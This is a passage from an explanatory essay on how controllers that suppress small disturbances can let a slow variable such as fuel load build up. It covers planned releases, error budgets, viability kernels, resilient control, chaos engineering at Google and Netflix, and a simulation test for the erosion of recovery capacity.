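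Planned releases also have costs that don't depend on the load, such as permits and crews. Adding a fixed cost F to each planned release changes the best time for it:

| Fixed cost F | Best load at which to release | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 22 | 35.0 |
| 2,500 | 60 | 69.8 |
| 10,000 | 149 | 94.1 |

If no uncontrolled event came first, releasing at load R would cost R + F/R a year, which is lowest at R = √F. The best release loads in the table are close to √F when the fixed cost F is small. When F is large, it is better to wait longer, because an uncontrolled event may release the load first and spare the manager the fixed cost. If damage is proportional to load, any fixed cost makes planned releases a net loss.

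F should also include the expected damage from a planned release going wrong. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 in extra damage adds 100 to F, which is enough to change the best policy from a release every year to one every ten years.

Planned releases also make early suppression much safer. If crews prevent half of the uncontrolled events, the yearly chance of one falls to 1 per cent. Without planned releases, average damage then roughly doubles from 99 to 199, but with a planned release at 10 it rises only from 9.7 to 9.8.

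A controller that minimises the number of releases would never plan one. Releasing at 10 cuts the average damage by 90 per cent but raises the number of releases from 2 to about 11 a century.

### Charging for the slow variable

Designers can also include the slow variable in the controller's model and penalise the controller for adding to it. The right penalty for a unit of load is the extra damage that unit will do later. In the example without planned releases, this is about 100 just after an event and about 200 once the load has reached 50. With planned releases at 10, it is about 10 at any load. The designer therefore has to know what managers will do in later years. If a budget cut ended the planned releases, a penalty of 10 would be far too low, and the controller would suppress disturbances that it should leave alone.

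The other difficulty is that a controller rewarded for improving a rough measure of the slow variable will improve the measure, perhaps without improving the system. For example, an agency that earns credit for each acre of fuel treatment has a reason to treat flat, accessible acres first, even if fuel is more dangerous elsewhere.

### Tolerating small failures and doing maintenance in calm periods

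A simpler design penalises the controller only when disturbances leave a safe band. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google does this for its online services with error budgets. A service that aims for 99.99 per cent availability has a budget of 0.01 per cent, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year. While any budget remains, its developers may launch new features. Once they have used it up, they stop all changes until it recovers, except urgent security fixes and repairs of whatever caused the problem.

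The budget also determines how fast people have to restore service. In an example from Treynor and colleagues, a service loses 26 of its 53 minutes to failures in five others it depends on. They expect one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, equivalent to 1.6 complete outages. The remaining 27 minutes therefore allow about 17 for each outage. Monitoring takes 2 minutes to raise an alert and an engineer takes 5 to start work, so the repair itself must take no more than 10. A band set without such a calculation may allow failures that nobody could stop in time.

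The main drawback of a band is that some tolerated disturbances will escalate. The best setting of μ in the sandpile still prevented a cascade in most rounds, so a wider band isn't always better. Treynor and colleagues also exclude systems such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, where even a rare failure is unacceptable.

Maintenance needs to be exempt from the penalty on interventions. Grid agents trained by machine learning often did better when they restored the grid's layout in calm periods, which a penalty on every action would discourage. A designer could give maintenance a separate allowance, large enough for the necessary work but small enough to prevent pointless switching. Calm periods suit maintenance because staff and spare equipment are free, but the calm may end while equipment is still out of service.

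### Staying where recovery is possible

These designs don't specify how much load is too much. Viability theory, a branch of control theory, can determine this limit by working backwards from what the controller can do. It starts with a safe set, which is all the states people consider acceptable. The viability kernel consists of the safe states from which some strategy can keep the system within the safe set indefinitely, despite any disturbances within stated limits.

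Suppose load grows by 10 per cent a year, crews can remove at most 2 units a year, and the system is safe while the load is no more than 30. At a load of 20, the crews can just keep up with the growth. At 21 they can't, but if they remove 2 units every year, the load will take 25 years to pass 30. During those years every measurement is in the safe range, but the system is already outside its kernel.

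If shocks can raise the load by as much as another 0.5 a year, the kernel shrinks further. The computation starts with the safe set and deletes every load from which the next year's load could exceed the limit even with the crews at full strength. This lowers the limit from 30 to 28.6. Repeating the step with the new limit gives 27.4, and the limit eventually settles at 15.

The kernel also depends on how many people are available. If the agency halves its crews, the limit falls from 15 to 5. A forest with a load of 10 is then immediately outside the kernel, although the forest itself hasn't changed. A large drop in the number of remote operators per robotaxi could have the same effect.

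A designer can use the kernel to penalise the loss of recoverable states instead of penalising actions. The controller then stays idle while the load is well inside the kernel and has to act as the load approaches the edge. Acting earlier can reduce later work, because holding the load at 15 against the largest shocks takes 2 units of work a year, while holding it at 5 takes 1. A controller that minimises its work over a long enough period would therefore keep the load low.

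The drawback is that the computation grows rapidly with the number of variables. A grid of 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10¹² for six. The kernel also protects only against disturbances within the limits the designer chose. De Lara's requirements on whole paths can also cover recovery time. He contrasts his framework with an earlier approach by Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant, which assigns probabilities to disturbances and lets the controller use only the current state.

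### Breaking some requirements at a price

If shocks in the example could reach 2.5 a year, more than the crews can remove, the kernel would be empty. No strategy could guarantee safety, so the controller would have to decide which requirements to break and by how much. Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, propose a way to make that decision in advance. Their controller chooses a plan z and a permitted violation s(ξ) for every possible disturbance ξ, and minimises

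J(z) + E[h(s(ξ))], subject to g(z, ξ) ≤ s(ξ)

J is the cost function for the plan, h is the penalty for a violation, and the original requirement is g(z, ξ) ≤ 0. At the best plan, relaxing a requirement any further would raise the expected penalty by as much as it lowered J. If the penalty grows with the square of the violation, the controller relaxes requirements most when they are hard to meet and when the disturbance is unlikely.

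The usual alternative, robust control, requires a plan to work with some minimum probability. Suppose a company can hold a reserve of z at a cost of z², and needs a reserve of 1 with 95 per cent probability and 10 with 5 per cent. If the plan only has to work 90 per cent of the time, the company holds 1 and is 9 short when it needs 10. If the plan must always work, the company holds 10 at a cost of 100. If instead a shortage of s costs 10s², the reserve that minimises expected cost is 3.3, which costs 11 and leaves the company 6.7 short when it needs 10.

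Chamon and colleagues prove that if the penalty for breaking a system's requirements is the same however badly they are broken, their controller chooses the same plan as a robust controller with some permitted failure rate. A penalty on the number of escalations is of this kind, so once an escalation is certain, limiting the damage does not reduce the penalty.

In one simulation by Chamon and colleagues, a drone had to push aside a box of unknown weight to reach its target. The robust plan succeeded only with the lightest of three boxes. The resilient plan exceeded its thrust limit to get the drone nearly to the target with the medium box, and stopped short with the heavy one. They accept that only the robust plan would be practical if the motors themselves set the limit, because the drone could not then exceed it. Their controller may also break a requirement in mild conditions if that improves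 performance enough.

"Resilience" here means adapting requirements after a shock, which is narrower than recovery capacity. A controller that adapts its requirements in this way could keep incurring penalties for small violations while load builds up undetected, unless the slow variable appears in the objective J or the constraints g.

### Planned outages and chaos engineering

Software engineers can cause failures deliberately with less risk than foresters, because they can confine them to a few users and usually stop them within minutes. Google's planned outages of Chubby come closest to the planned releases described above. Chubby is a service that lets programs on many machines agree on which of them controls a shared resource. It failed so rarely that engineers built other services that went down whenever it did.

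Google's *Service Level Objectives* advises engineers not to exceed a target by much, because users come to rely on the performance they actually get. Engineers deliberately take down Chubby, Google's lock service, in any quarter when real failures have not brought its availability below target. A target of 99.99 per cent, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. The slow variable is the number of services that can't cope without Chubby, and each planned outage reveals the new ones before many more accumulate. Google explains the reasoning but gives no figures for how much the practice reduced later outages.

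Netflix causes failures in its own systems mainly to find out whether its safeguards work. Ariel Tseitlin, then its director of cloud solutions, described the early tools in ACM Queue in 2013. Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers during normal operation, and Chaos Gorilla simulates the loss of a whole data centre. Netflix tried each tool in a test environment before using it on live services. Teams could opt out of Chaos Monkey, which is a weakness if the teams running the most fragile services are the most likely to opt out.

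The practice became known as chaos engineering. As *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes it, engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour, predict that a fault will not change it, introduce the fault for one group of users, and compare that group with a control group.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix automated experiments that deliberately cause failures. In the main example, the system makes the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching fail for 1 per cent of users, and compares them with another 1 per cent for whom it works normally. Both groups should still be able to start videos. Netflix built the system partly because backup responses run less often than normal ones, so engineers are less sure that they work.

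The automated experiments revealed timeouts that engineers had set wrongly, and services that were more important than their owners had intended. But Basiri and colleagues do not report whether outages became rarer. In one case, an experiment showed that the system could handle errors from a certain service. The system later had a real incident in which none of that service's machines appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The tool couldn't imitate that failure. A fault that affects only one rare brand of television can also go unnoticed, because it barely changes the total number of videos started.

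The most concrete evidence of a benefit comes from September 2014, when Amazon had to restart about a tenth of its cloud servers. InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014) reports that 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database machines were restarted, and that 22 of those did not restart successfully. Netflix's software replaced the 22 with little human help, and the company reported no downtime. Netflix had begun deliberately shutting down such machines a year earlier, and had built the replacement software so that it could do this.

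This was a real shock, but there was no comparison group, and Netflix kept three copies of all its data. If the copies had been placed at random, the chance that all three copies of a given item were on the 22 lost machines would have been less than one in a million. Redundancy alone might therefore have prevented downtime that weekend. The deliberate failures more plausibly explain the quick replacement of the machines, which restored the reserve before another failure could use it up.

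Deliberately causing a failure to test a system can lead to a real emergency. Google's *Emergency Response* describes one such case. According to bitmaybewise's *SRE book notes*, Google's engineers had not tried out their procedures for reversing the test. The procedures were faulty and made the outage longer, so Google now requires that they be thoroughly tested before large exercises.

To limit the danger, Netflix runs its automated experiments only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work. Together, the experiments affect at most 5 per cent of traffic in any region. They stop early if too many users have problems, and don't run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a troubled region. Because of these limits, the experiments can't show how the company would cope with a large failure at night.

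*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a literature review, finds that authors disagree about whether to experiment on live systems. It concludes that live experiments are generally preferable if engineers can control the faults. This conclusion does not apply to prescribed burning, because a forest manager can't stop a fire the way an engineer can stop a test.

### A test for erosion

Chaos experiments find weaknesses that exist today, but not whether a controller is slowly creating them. To test for that, researchers need a simulator that includes the slow variable, and a less active controller to compare with the one under test. They could then proceed as follows:

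1. Run both controllers from the same starting state through the same long sequence of disturbances. Record the slow variable and the size of every correction.
2. Save copies of both systems at intervals, for example every ten years.
3. Switch the controller off in each copy. If the system can't run without one, give both copies the same simple backup controller.
4. Apply a small shock to some copies and measure how long they take to return. Apply increasingly large shocks to others and record the largest that they survive.
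5. Repeat step 4 with the original controllers switched on.
6. Reset the slow variable to its starting value in further copies, and apply the same shocks again.

Step 4 has to measure engineering and ecological resilience separately because they can change in opposite directions. Switching the controllers off removes corrections that might hide the system's weakening. If both copies then have the same backup, or none, any difference between them must come from the state in which each controller left its copy.

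The simulation has to last longer than the build-up, which may take longer than expected. In the load example, if nobody plans any releases, crews who halve the number of uncontrolled events eventually double the average damage. Yet over the first 100 years, starting from no load, the crews reduce the expected total damage by 23 per cent. Damage per year is higher with the crews only from year 125, and total damage only from year 188. A century-long simulation that compared only damage would therefore favour the wrong policy. Steps 2 to 4 can reveal the problem sooner, because the testers apply large shocks instead of waiting for them.

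| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The largest survivable shock shrinks over the years under the tested controller but not under the less active one, and recovers when testers reset the slow variable | Erosion, caused by the slow variable |
| It shrinks equally under both | Something other than the difference between the controllers is weakening the system |
| With the controllers on, it is smaller under the tested one from the start and does not change | A weak controller, but no erosion |
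| It shrinks under the tested controller only when the controller is off | The system depends increasingly on its controller |
| Over a run longer than the build-up, it never falls behind the result for the less active controller | No erosion large enough for the test to detect |

The last result rules out erosion only for the kinds of shock the testers applied, and how reliable it is depends on how many they applied. Distinguishing a survival rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent takes about 200 shocks for each controller, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. Even if a system survives all 300 shocks in a test, the true rate of collapse could be as high as 1 per cent.

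Testers should also run a controller that is certain to erode recovery capacity, such as one that adds load and never releases it, to check that their simulator can show the erosion. Kreider's fire model would fail this check because no fire in it affects the next. A one-week simulation of a grid whose demand never grows would also fail.

To find out whether operators are losing their skills, an organisation would have to make the same operators take over by hand in repeated exercises over several years, and compare them with operators who have less automation. A simulator can't show this. Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme, founded in 2006, at least includes people. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, it deliberately causes failures in business processes as well as in technology.

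If the test finds that the controller erodes recovery capacity, the controller may still be worth keeping. Suppose it prevents 5 units of minor damage a year but makes a once-a-century disaster worse by 300. The added harm averages 3 units a year, which is less than the damage prevented. If the disaster came every 50 years, the added harm would average 6 units a year, and the controller would do more harm than good. The test can measure how much worse the disaster becomes, but testers have to estimate how often it will happen from other evidence.
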